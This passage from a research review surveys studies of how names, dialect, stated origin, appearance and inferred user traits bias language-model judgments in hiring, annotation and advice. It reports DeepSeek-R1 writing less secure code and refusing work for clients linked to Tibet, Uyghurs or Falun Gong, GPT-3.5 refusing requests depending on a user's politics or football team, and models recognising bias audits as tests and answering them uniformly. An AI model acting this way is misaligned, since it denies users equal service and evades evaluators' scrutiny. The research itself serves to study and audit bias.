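None of the other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5 was also the only model that significantly favoured men. Ten of the 12 newer models with results for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

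These gaps understate how often a name changed the outcome. The largest gap in favour of Black names, 3.0 points, came from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, which gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). For a gap of that size, about 2,180 of these pairs must have favoured the Black name and about 1,460 the White one. Much of the influence therefore seems to depend on the particular name rather than the race it suggests, and it cancels out in the average. Some of the differences may also be noise, because models can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0.

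Race and gender should not affect hiring decisions, so the correct gap between groups is zero. Gao and colleagues count a preference for either group as a failure of equal treatment.

### Company details and strict selection

Real hiring prompts contain more than a short profile and a job title. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models that look unbiased in a simple audit still do when the prompt is more realistic. They used real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and always included one of four instructions not to discriminate. In the simple version, four open-weight models showed racial gaps in interview rates of at most about 2 percentage points.

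Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had also looked unbiased, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The largest gap across all the tests was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

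The language about diversity on Meta's careers page doesn't seem to explain the gaps. They stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed phrases such as "people from all backgrounds". They also appeared with General Motors and the software company Palantir, so no single company's text can be responsible.

Measuring bias as a gap in acceptance rates may explain part of the difference between simple and realistic tests. Suppose that a name always raises the log-odds of "yes" by 0.4. If a model would otherwise accept 98% of candidates, the rate rises by only about 0.7 points, but if it would accept 50%, the rate rises by about 10 points. A stricter prompt could reveal an influence that was already there. At the other extreme, a model that rejects everyone shows no gap. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected almost all candidates when told to be selective, so Karvonen and Marks had to use an older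 Claude model for that test. Comparing log-odds would show whether the added details create the bias or only make it visible.

Removing the name may not solve the problem, because other details can signal race. Karvonen and Marks added a line to résumés without names, saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, to signal White ones. When the prompt included details about Meta, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and a highly selective one that used details about General Motors.

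Employers can legitimately consider an applicant's college, so this result is harder to interpret than one about names. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges may differ in prestige or in what they are known for. Their best evidence that race matters is that the gap shrank when they removed a signal for race, derived from other texts, from the model's activations. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites work on a subtler proxy, the prose of résumés, from which nine open-weight models could still infer demographic identity after identifying details were removed.

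### Why the audits disagree

Other audits have found that models disadvantage Black candidates. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and other models to score résumés rather than accept or reject them. The team reports in VoxDev's *AI in hiring* that the models gave the roughly 361,000 invented résumés higher scores when they had women's names and lower scores when they had Black men's names. Karvonen and Marks put these differences at only 1% to 2%.

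Some models also preferred women in 2024, when Wang and Wu's *JobFair* found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, with the worst bias in healthcare. GPT-3.5's preference for men in the audit by Gao and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about older models in general. GPT-3.5 is the only model from 2023 in their study, so the change they describe "across model generations" relies on one model as its starting point.

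The most lopsided result came from a different kind of model, the embedding model, which turns text into vectors. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) treated hiring as a search problem, ranking résumés by how close their vectors were to the job description's. The trade publication HR Dive reports that the three models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

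Like Leak-Rate, these percentages measure how often a preference occurs, not how strong it is, so the 85% is not comparable to a gap of 12 points. The tasks also differ, because an embedding model does not decide whether to interview anyone. Training that teaches a chatbot to avoid discrimination in its answers may have little effect on the distance between two vectors. This result is more like what Caliskan and colleagues found in word embeddings in 2017 than like a chatbot's yes or no.

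The choice of control can change the conclusion. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compares résumés that have names with the same résumés without names. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate for a fraud-related job a lower score when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had none. Comparing just one of these groups with the nameless résumé would make the model appear to discriminate against that group, although names from all three groups had a similar effect.

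Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the format of the question explains the disagreements. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran compared question formats in hiring, lending and medical triage, using two open-weight models (Kimi K3 and a large Qwen3.5 model) and three closed ones (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra). Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four, which took 40,726 queries in all.

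The models could often identify the ranking task as a test, a problem that also affects other audits. When the four applications were identical except for names of different races, the models ranked them all equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not by themselves show that the models treat races fairly. When asked what such a request was for, without any hint, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison by using applications of different quality and rotating the names, so that each group had strong and weak applications equally often.

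None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance. In hiring, the acceptance rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of uncertainty excludes a difference above about half a point. Black applicants were rated slightly higher, by 0.047 on the five-point scale, which is about half the effect in the charity study. For rankings in lending and triage, the test was not sensitive enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the charity study.

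Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about twice the largest difference between name groups, though the data are too noisy to show that the effect is reliably larger. In one follow-up test, Black applicants were rated 0.32 points lower, but Vohra and Ravikiran noticed that these applicants' names had ended up on weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

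| Audit | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | three embedding models | match résumés to jobs | White names favoured 85% of the time |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and others | score résumés | higher scores for women, lower for Black men |
| Karvonen and Marks | chat models up to 2025 | yes or no, with company details | up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates |
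| Gao and colleagues | 14 models, 2023 to 2026 | yes or no, from a short profile | GPT-3.5 favours White names by 2.1 points; later models favour Black names by up to 3.0 or show no clear gap |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | five models from 2026 | rate, accept or rank | no group difference that survives correction |

The audits in the table differ in model, task and period, so the table can't show which of these matters most. But the results are less contradictory than they look. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias in their simple setting. These audits don't show that current models are free of this bias, because none of them combined the newest models with realistic company details. Each result applies only to the model and prompt tested, so a company that changes either one has to test again.

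### Better job prospects, worse character

A name can affect a judgment about someone's character even if it doesn't affect whether they get an interview. Researchers increasingly use language models to annotate, or label, large numbers of texts, for example by tone or by the personality of the person described. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) inserted names suggesting an Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or White person into 211 short biographical texts. The study asked 19 models 39 yes-or-no questions about the person described, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable. Together with an experiment on dialect, this produced more than 4 million judgments.

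On hireability, the minorities came out ahead. All 19 models said "yes" more often for Arab and Black names than for White names on the same text, by an average of 7.6 points for Arab names and 3.1 for Black ones. Judgments of character mostly went the other way:

- Models called people with Black names self-disciplined 6.0 points less often than people with White names, and aggressive 1.2 points more often.
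- They called people with Asian names intelligent 4.3 points more often, but confident 3.6 points less often and sociable 4.0 points less often.
- People with Hispanic names were more often intelligent (3.6 points) and more often poor (2.2 points) in the models' judgment.

Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models not to discriminate by name in hiring, because this is the best-known test, and have overcorrected there while leaving the other stereotypes in place. This would also explain the preferences for Black candidates in the hiring audits. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. Comparing the same models before and after instruction tuning would test it.

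Because of this pattern, the same name could help an applicant at a company that asks a model whether to hire them and hurt them at a company that asks it to score their self-discipline.

Most of the differences are small, and Törnberg's strongest evidence is their consistency. For example, 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as more aggressive, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. If the models were independent and the names had no effect, at least 18 of 19 would give the higher rating to Black names about once in 26,000 tries. But the models are not independent, because they were given the same texts with the same names and probably share much of their training data. Of the 2,964 tests, one for each combination of model, question and group, 116 were significant after correction. The effects may be smaller for ordinary names, because Törnberg used an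 embedding model to pick the names most distinctive of each group.

Annotation usually records what a text says about a person, so the person's name isn't useful for it, even though a name could be weak evidence for some of these labels. Average incomes differ between ethnic groups in the United States, for example, so a name might correctly shift a guess about poverty a little. But if a researcher wants to know whether newspapers portray Hispanic people as poor, a model that relies on its own assumption about Hispanic names when it labels the articles will make that portrayal look more common than it is.

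### Dialect as a cue

Race can also influence a model's judgment of someone through their dialect. In 2024, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English and African American English, and asked for adjectives to describe the speaker. The models chose more negative adjectives for speakers of African American English. The adjectives were more favorable when the prompt stated the speaker's race than when only the dialect suggested it.

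Törnberg's dialect experiment shows how large this effect can be. It uses 35 pairs of texts that express the same content in two ways, one of them with features of African American English such as "ain't" or a dropped "is". The differences are much larger than those for names:

| Judgment | Change in "yes" answers for African American English |
|---|---|
| professional tone | −77.4 points |
| educated speaker | −68.8 points |
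| hireable | −30.5 points |
| intelligent | −17.9 points |
| self-disciplined | −14.8 points |
| angry | +15.3 points |
| toxic | +9.1 points |

All 19 models rated speakers of the dialect as less hireable, although all of them rated people with Black names as more hireable. This fits the idea that developers have corrected the models' reaction to names but missed their reaction to dialect. Someone who audited these models by changing only names would conclude that they favour Black applicants.

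Törnberg argues that the lower ratings of professional tone have no linguistic basis, because African American English follows grammatical rules as consistently as any other variety. This is right about the grammar, but many people use "professional tone" to mean closeness to the standard language, and that definition partly explains the lower rating. Dialect can also be legitimate evidence in a narrow case, such as whether an applicant for an editing job can write standard English. It is much harder to defend as evidence of intelligence or self-discipline, since people learn a dialect from those around them. Törnberg also constructed the texts by applying dialect features systematically, which is a limitation because real writing may contain fewer of them.

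The link between language and social group is not limited to English. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, studied a variety of Dutch that developed among young people in multicultural cities. It takes many words from other languages, such as "doekoe" for money, from the Surinamese language Sranan. Seven models received lists drawn from 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents and had to assign each word to one of two people, for example Mohamed or Martijn. The score compares assignments that match the stereotype with those that go against it:

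score = (matching − opposite) / (matching + opposite)

The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, meaning that about 94% and 90% of words matched the stereotype. Qwen3-30B scored only 0.05. A group of 40 Dutch speakers scored 0.84 on a shorter version of the same task.

This association is probably accurate as a guess about who uses the words. If a model has to choose between Mohamed and Martijn, "Mohamed" is a reasonable answer for "doekoe", and most people chose it too. The association becomes a problem only when it affects a judgment to which the speaker's background is irrelevant. The Dutch study does not test such judgments, but Oldenhof and colleagues describe German research from 2025 in which similar associations affected simulated hiring. The models in that research linked dialect speakers with traits such as being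 uneducated or careless.

In both the German and the Dutch work, naming the dialect in the prompt strengthened the association. This seems to contradict the American finding that models give more favorable judgments when race is stated explicitly. The difference may arise because developers have trained models to be careful about words such as "Black", but not about "Straattaal" or the name of a German dialect. The tasks also differ, since in a word-sorting task the model can learn from the label which groups it is supposed to tell apart.

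### Judging a statement by its author

Names and dialects only hint at where someone comes from. *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025, *Science Advances*) tested the effect of stating an author's origin outright. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 controversial topics, for a total of 4,800. The models then rated how far they agreed with each statement, from 0% to 100%, under ten versions of its source. One version gave no source, and others attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, or to a language model. This produced 192,000 assessments.

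Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Agreement fell when the author was supposedly from China, and it fell most in DeepSeek, which is itself Chinese. Across all topics, DeepSeek's ratings were 6.18 points lower than without a source. The differences were larger for statements about politics and international relations:

| Model | Change when the author is "a person from China" |
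|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.43 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.22 points |
| Mistral | −4.51 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.64 points |

The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press article about the study, describes a strong anti-Chinese bias across all models. This description fits the results for DeepSeek and Grok on these topics but overstates the result for o3-mini.

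The effect varies by topic, which suggests that it is not a general dislike of Chinese authors. DeepSeek gave a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese person should be expected to support the government's position. Its score for a defence of press freedom fell from 95% to 20% for a similar reason. But the effect was not visible on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with supposedly Chinese authors (by 1.17 points) and slightly less with American ones (by 1.47). Scores could also fall for Americans on other topics, as when Grok gave a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA".

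Germani and Spitale conclude that the models treat people as likely to share their government's views and lower the rating when a statement doesn't fit those views. The models are then rating how likely the person is to have written the statement, instead of whether it is right. A Chinese author's nationality is legitimate evidence about the first but has almost no bearing on the second. It could matter for a claim that depends on the author's own experience, such as an account of daily life in Beijing, but an argument about Taiwan is equally good or bad whoever makes it.

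If this explanation is correct, people who disagree with their own government lose most. A Chinese author should then also get a higher rating than an anonymous one for defending Beijing's position. The study gives only limited evidence on this, because the models wrote the statements themselves and mostly wrote ones that all four models agreed with. A set of statements balanced between opposing positions would test this better.

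Attributing the text to another language model had much smaller effects. It lowered agreement by 0.85 points in Mistral, 0.53 in DeepSeek and 0.34 in Grok, and raised it by 0.60 in o3-mini.

### A famous backer

A famous backer can make a language model favor a business model. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to judge, as an investor, which of two business models was more likely to succeed. They then added a sentence saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed "this model". Compared with the unknown name, Thiel's name raised the preference by 12.7 percentage points and Musk's by 13.2.

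The backer is relevant to the question Camuffo and colleagues asked, though they call this effect contamination by an irrelevant cue. A famous investor brings money, contacts and publicity, and has presumably looked at the business before investing. All of this makes success more likely. An increase of 12 or 13 points may be too large, but some increase is justified. If the question were which business model is better written, the backer would be irrelevant and any increase would be leakage.

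The control is also flawed, because the unknown person is Saeid Kazemi, one of the paper's own authors, whose name differs from the other two in the origin it suggests as well as in fame. Törnberg's results show that a difference in suggested origin can affect a judgment on its own. An unknown backer called Peter or Paul would have isolated the effect of fame. The experiment also used only one pair of business models, with 20 runs for each name, so it provides little evidence of how large the effect usually is.

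### Faces and outfits

Models that accept images can pick up cues that a written application leaves out. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models show the halo effect for attractive people. They used a beauty filter to make a second version of each photograph in a set of 462 people. Human raters had found 96% of the faces more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. Seven open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters chose between two descriptions of the person, such as "confident" and "insecure", in 91 scenarios about jobs, character and living conditions.

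On average, the filter significantly changed a model's answers in 83.8% of the scenarios. For the 33 choices between a good and a bad trait, the figure was 92.6%, and the filtered face got the good trait in almost every case. (The paper's abstract gives slightly higher numbers than its results table.) These percentages again measure how often the filter had an effect, not how large the effect was, and with hundreds of faces, even a small shift can be statistically significant. The models also had no option to say that they couldn't tell.

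Looks cannot be legitimate evidence about character traits in this experiment, because both photographs show the same person and a filter doesn't make anyone more trustworthy. Gulati and colleagues also included eight pairs of jobs, such as model and make-up artist, for which attractiveness could reasonably influence a guess, and found an effect in 91.1% of those cases. The filter may also have changed more than attractiveness, for instance by making people look younger, so beauty alone may not have caused all of the differences.

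The halo can extend from a person to an object. Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, bought a gold-coloured necklace for $2.43 and photographed it in four settings: flat on a surface, with casual clothes in a recycling yard, at a party, and with a blazer in front of a wood-panelled wall. Four models estimated its price about ten times for each photograph. These are the average estimates, rounded to the nearest dollar (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high estimates):

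| Model | Flat | Yard | Party | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $19 | $19 | $29 | $62 |
| GPT-5.6 | $31 | $46 | $129 | $61 |
| Grok 4.5 | $33 | $50 | $45 | $62 |
| Kimi K3 | $46 | $29 | $50 | $104 |

Every model priced the necklace 1.9 to 3.3 times as high in the formal photograph as in the flat one. GPT-5.6 gave its highest estimate for the party photograph. Grok's estimates seem to have depended mainly on whether somebody was wearing the necklace, since its estimate for the formal photograph was not significantly higher than for the one in the recycling yard.

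Comparing the estimates with the price Lee paid would exaggerate the effect of the outfit. Kimi's estimate with the formal outfit is about 43 times that price, but its estimate for the necklace laid flat was already 18.7 times the price. The outfit accounts for only the remaining factor of 2.28 (18.7 × 2.28 ≈ 43). The high baseline may be reasonable, because $15 to $40 is a plausible shop price for such a necklace and a photograph doesn't show what someone paid online.

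The effect also occurred without images. When Lee described the clothes and settings in words, six models gave prices 2.2 to 3.9 times higher for the formal description than for the recycling yard description. The exact ratios are uncertain because the descriptions also differed slightly in the jewellery. Still, the result suggests that the association between expensive surroundings and expensive objects comes at least partly from language.

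An outfit is weak but legitimate evidence about the price of a necklace. People in tailored blazers probably wear expensive jewellery more often than people in recycling yards do, so a model that can't examine the metal might reasonably consider the outfit. The right ratio is therefore likely to be above 1, though nobody has measured it. The experiment can't establish that ratio, because it used a single cheap necklace in a setting where the outfit was bound to mislead. One could calculate how much the outfit reveals, and whether models give it too much weight, from photographs of many necklaces of known price worn by their actual owners. It might still be right to ignore the outfit in an insurance claim, since otherwise a well-dressed person would get more money for the same necklace.

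## How guesses about the user change the answer

The attribute can also belong to the person asking. In an example from *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), a user says he is a man and then discusses stereotypically female hobbies such as clothing design. Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model ends up treating him as a woman. Researchers call it implicit personalization when a model adapts its answers to traits it has inferred from such cues.

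The usual explanation is that when a user mentions a hobby, a team or a topic, the model forms an internal estimate of who the user is, and this estimate changes a later answer. There is good evidence that models form such estimates in artificial conversations, but much weaker evidence that they do so in real ones.

### From a hobby to an estimate

Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, a simulated user says hello, sometimes stating an age, gender, race or economic status, and then sends six messages about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Each item is either neutral, like bread, or stereotypical of one group, like miso soup for Asian users or beer for men.

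The researchers read the model's guess about the user's race by inserting the words "I think the race of this user is" and applying a probe to the activations at that point. They had trained the probe only on introductions in which the user either states their race or gives no information. So if the probe outputs "Asian" after a chat about miso soup, the activations resemble those that follow a user saying they are Asian.

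In neutral conversations, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 7.4% of the time. In conversations with stereotypically Asian items, the rate rose to 98.8%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it rose from 0% to 24.6%. Users would hardly notice, because the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to "What is my race?" Indirect requests revealed more. When asked for a story about the user at a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

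The probe is not fully reliable. It tended to classify users as children even in neutral conversations, and its output for Gemma became more random as these conversations went on. The inserted sentence also prompts the model to guess, so the model may form its estimate only then, and not while it recommends a restaurant.

When users stated their group, the stereotypes had less effect but still had some. For some groups, including white and non-binary users, the probe found the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of Gemma's conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. In Llama's conversations, it found the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. A hobby should not affect the model's guess once the user has stated their group.

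### From the estimate to the answer

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Neplenbroek and colleagues also changed the activations by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for the stated group. This made the stated group the model's most expected one in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in every conversation. The models also mentioned that group more often in their answers. When the multiple was too large, the answer consisted only of the group's name.

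Pushing the activations toward "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The experiment therefore shows that changing the activations can make the model mention a group, but not that its ordinary answers depend on those activations.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, avoided asking the model about the user. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one of which contained cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or playground games. Both ended with a request for five films. At the last token of the request, they measured how far the cues had moved the activations:

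s = ‖A(with cues) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. If the difference has length 12 and the activations for the request alone have length 60, s is 0.2. Yan and colleagues compared s with how much the plots of the recommended films differed between the two conversations. The correlation reached 0.87 for cues for Asian users in a Llama model. Cues for Black users and for children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues for White users did not change any model's recommendations. Removing the average difference from the activations often suppressed the change in recommendations.

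The correlation of 0.87 is the highest of 45, and many of the others were close to zero, mostly where the recommendations had hardly changed. A more basic problem is that s captures every difference between the two conversations. Talk of playground games could make children's films more likely by association, just as "koalas" leads to "eucalyptus", without the model estimating the user's age. One could check this by attributing the games to someone else, such as the user's nephew, as with Henry's koalas and Michael's food.

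### Topics in real conversations

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used 34,532 real conversations between people and chatbots. The participants had reported their own age, gender, ethnicity and other details. The researchers followed each conversation with questions on five subjects, such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor, and recorded the answers of three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

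The differences between groups were small. Where salary advice differed significantly, the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average and by $883 at most. For the yes-or-no subjects, the average gap was less than one question in 50. But salary advice after two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000.

That contrast is somewhat unfair, because individual quirks cancel out in a group average and the $20,000 is an extreme case. It is better to compare pairs of users. These are the average differences between two users in the salary that Gemma 3 recommended:

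| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Two users from the same group who discuss the same topic get advice that differs by $1,483. A different topic adds $173 to $194 to that difference, and a different group adds only $4 to $25, so most of the variation has some other source. Part of it may be finer differences in topic, since this dataset sorts conversations into just 22 broad clusters.

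In the second dataset, each of the 560 fixed opening prompts counted as a topic. A regression on topics, writing style and demographics in this dataset accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice, and topics were the strongest predictors. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about budget travel or job searches. The salary questions already describe the job and the user's experience, so the user's travel plans should not affect the advice.

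Topics can also act as proxies for demographic groups. Younger people discuss job searches more often, which helps to explain why they get slightly lower salary recommendations. People in Europe and the Americas mention pets more often, and after conversations about pets the models are more likely to recommend a doctor for the same symptoms. Adding topics to the regressions reduced the influence of demographic attributes by about 15%, so topics account for only part of that influence.

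The models were also bad at working out who the users were. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, tried to identify seven user attributes from the conversations, but it did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Probes on two smaller models did only slightly better than chance. Accurate guesses about users therefore can't be the main reason the advice differs.

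A model's guesses about users could still affect its advice even if they are inaccurate. A model might guess that everyone who asks about cheap flights is poor and recommend lower salaries to all of them, including the rich ones. Because the regressions include the users' actual attributes and not the model's guesses, this would appear as an effect of the topic. Comparing the advice with the probe's output for each conversation would better test whether the guesses affect the advice.

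The results also depend on the kind of cue, as they did in Törnberg's tests with names and dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) shows this by comparing names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels for the same groups, and *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) shows it by comparing six ways of conveying a persona.

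### Football fans and refusals

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) found that a user's favourite sports team could affect whether GPT-3.5 would help them. They began each conversation with a short biography of the user, written by ChatGPT, and followed it with a request that the model refused only some of the time, such as a question about how people cheat on tests.

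GPT-3.5 refused more often when a request conflicted with the user's stated politics. It refused requests for right-wing positions from 76% of liberals and 44% of conservatives, and requests for left-wing positions from 40% of liberals and 68% of conservatives. Even when football fans did not state their politics, the model refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers more than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, by 5% for forbidden information, 7% for right-wing requests and 10% for left-wing ones.

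To find out whether the model was inferring politics from the team, Li and colleagues compared each fan's pattern of refusals with those of conservatives and liberals:

score = correlation with conservatives − correlation with liberals

A fan would score 0.15 if the model's refusals to them correlated at 0.70 with its refusals to conservatives and at 0.55 with its refusals to liberals. Teams with more Republican fans had higher scores (a correlation of 0.42), so the fans' politics account for about 18% of the variation in scores between teams (0.42² ≈ 0.18).

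Politics doesn't explain the treatment of Chargers fans, though, because the model refused both their left-wing and right-wing requests more often. Other details in the biographies may have contributed, since two sets of biographies written for the same ethnic group led to different refusal rates for forbidden information. GPT-3.5 is also out of date, so these results don't show how current models behave.

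### Stored facts in unrelated answers

Many assistants now store facts about their users and add them to the prompt of every new conversation. This helps when a vegetarian asks for recipes, but an old remark can also influence an answer months later.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions, each with a list of stored facts about the user, some from parts of the user's life unrelated to the question. A language model judged whether these facts had improperly influenced the answer. The median failure rate was 53%, and rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a large Qwen3 model that reasons before answering. One common error was to apply the user's attributes to someone else in a similar situation.

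These rates are too high as estimates for ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of facts and questions that made models fail, and they counted a question as failed if any of three answers was bad. If each answer fails independently with probability p, then

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.53

and p is about 0.22. In practice, a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again, so the rate for a single answer lies somewhere between 22% and 53%.

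When the researchers randomly swapped the lists of facts between questions, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer. Most of the failures therefore seem to require some link in theme or wording between the stored fact and the question.

How the facts reach the model also matters. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked questions unrelated to the user's interests and scored how well the answers avoided unnecessary personal details. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini had no such details to bring up and scored 99.9 out of 100. With four memory systems, it scored between 38 and 78. The simplest system did best, and the systems often retrieved facts even when none were relevant.

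Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, separately tested user profiles and retrieved conversations on questions whose answers do not depend on the user. They report that irrelevant personalization caused an average degradation of 45.9% across 13 models. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, found that stored user attributes such as age, occupation or disability changed four models' written reasoning on open-ended questions, even when the final answers still looked plausible.

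### When the memory contains guesses

A model may add its own guesses to what it stores about a user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gives 12 models three facts about a user and measures how often their personalised answers contain claims that these facts don't support. The rates are between 35% and 49%. In a small follow-up, nine of the models kept adding guessed attributes to their memory, about 5 to 15 per round, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of earlier ones. That test used only two invented users, and its prompt told the models to preserve existing attributes. Still, unless the memory marks which entries are guesses, the model will treat them as facts in later conversations.

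Some researchers want models to guess more about users. In *VIBE-BENCH*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out that users rarely state every preference, and they test whether models can infer an unstated one from a user's profile. In one task, the model has to infer the user's main personality trait from up to four conversations about work and leisure, then choose the way of coping with distress that psychological research associates with that trait.

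On average, models chose the expected strategy only 21.5% of the time without the user's history and 18.4% with all of it. Two models that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned for the task were right every time when the profile stated the preference, but 18% to 19% of the time when they had to infer it.

A low score may not be bad for users, because the "correct" strategy comes from an average tendency among people with a certain trait, and a particular user might prefer something else. Jiang and colleagues call such links weak priors that should not override what users say they want. The result does show that a longer history isn't necessarily a better basis for personalisation.

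Memory can also carry a user's prejudices into decisions about other people. In Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, a simulated user sent 100 ordinary questions, up to 30% of which contained a prejudiced story or assumption. Every 20 turns, the researchers had the model score people who differed only in an attribute such as race or age, for example to set a salary. They measured bias by how far the average scores of the K groups spread around their mean:

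bias = √[Σ (group average − overall average)² / K]

If three groups average 70, 66 and 62 points, the bias is √(32 / 3) ≈ 3.3. Across three memory systems, bias tended to grow in the larger open models but changed little in GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. DeepSeek-V3.1's bias rose by 5.65 points with one memory system and 1.72 with another.

When the user's prejudiced remarks concerned only one kind of group, bias against other kinds also increased in 70% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For example, stories that portrayed poor people as unreliable often went along with lower scores for racial minorities. Remarks about age, however, often reduced other biases. The experiment deliberately supplied the prejudice, so it doesn't show that memory produces bias by itself, but an aside in a question about something else still shouldn't affect a stranger's salary.

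### Code for a client in Tibet

Telling a model whom its work is for can also affect the quality of that work. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, write code. It combined 50 tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, most of which added an irrelevant detail about the client, and ran each combination five times. Another language model rated the security of the code.

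Without any such detail, 19% of the programs were vulnerable. When the client was "an industrial control system based in Tibet", the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

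The Tibet figure on its own is weak evidence. It represents 68 vulnerable programs out of 250, about 20 more than in the baseline. With 120 altered prompts, one or two differences of this size could arise by chance. An industrial control system may also need different code, so the figure should be compared with the result for the same system based in the United States. CrowdStrike tested American clients too but doesn't give that result. The finding that several related groups had a similar effect is more convincing.

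The cause is unknown. CrowdStrike thinks deliberate sabotage is unlikely. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line may have given these names negative associations, which then made its work worse in general. This isn't a useful adaptation, because a client in Tibet needs secure code as much as anyone else.

### Stated needs and guessed ones

Adapting to the user is sometimes reasonable. People don't want to repeat in every conversation that they are vegetarian, and an assistant that ignored everything it could infer would often be less helpful. If a user mentions homework from a fourth-grade teacher, the model should probably explain things as it would to a child.

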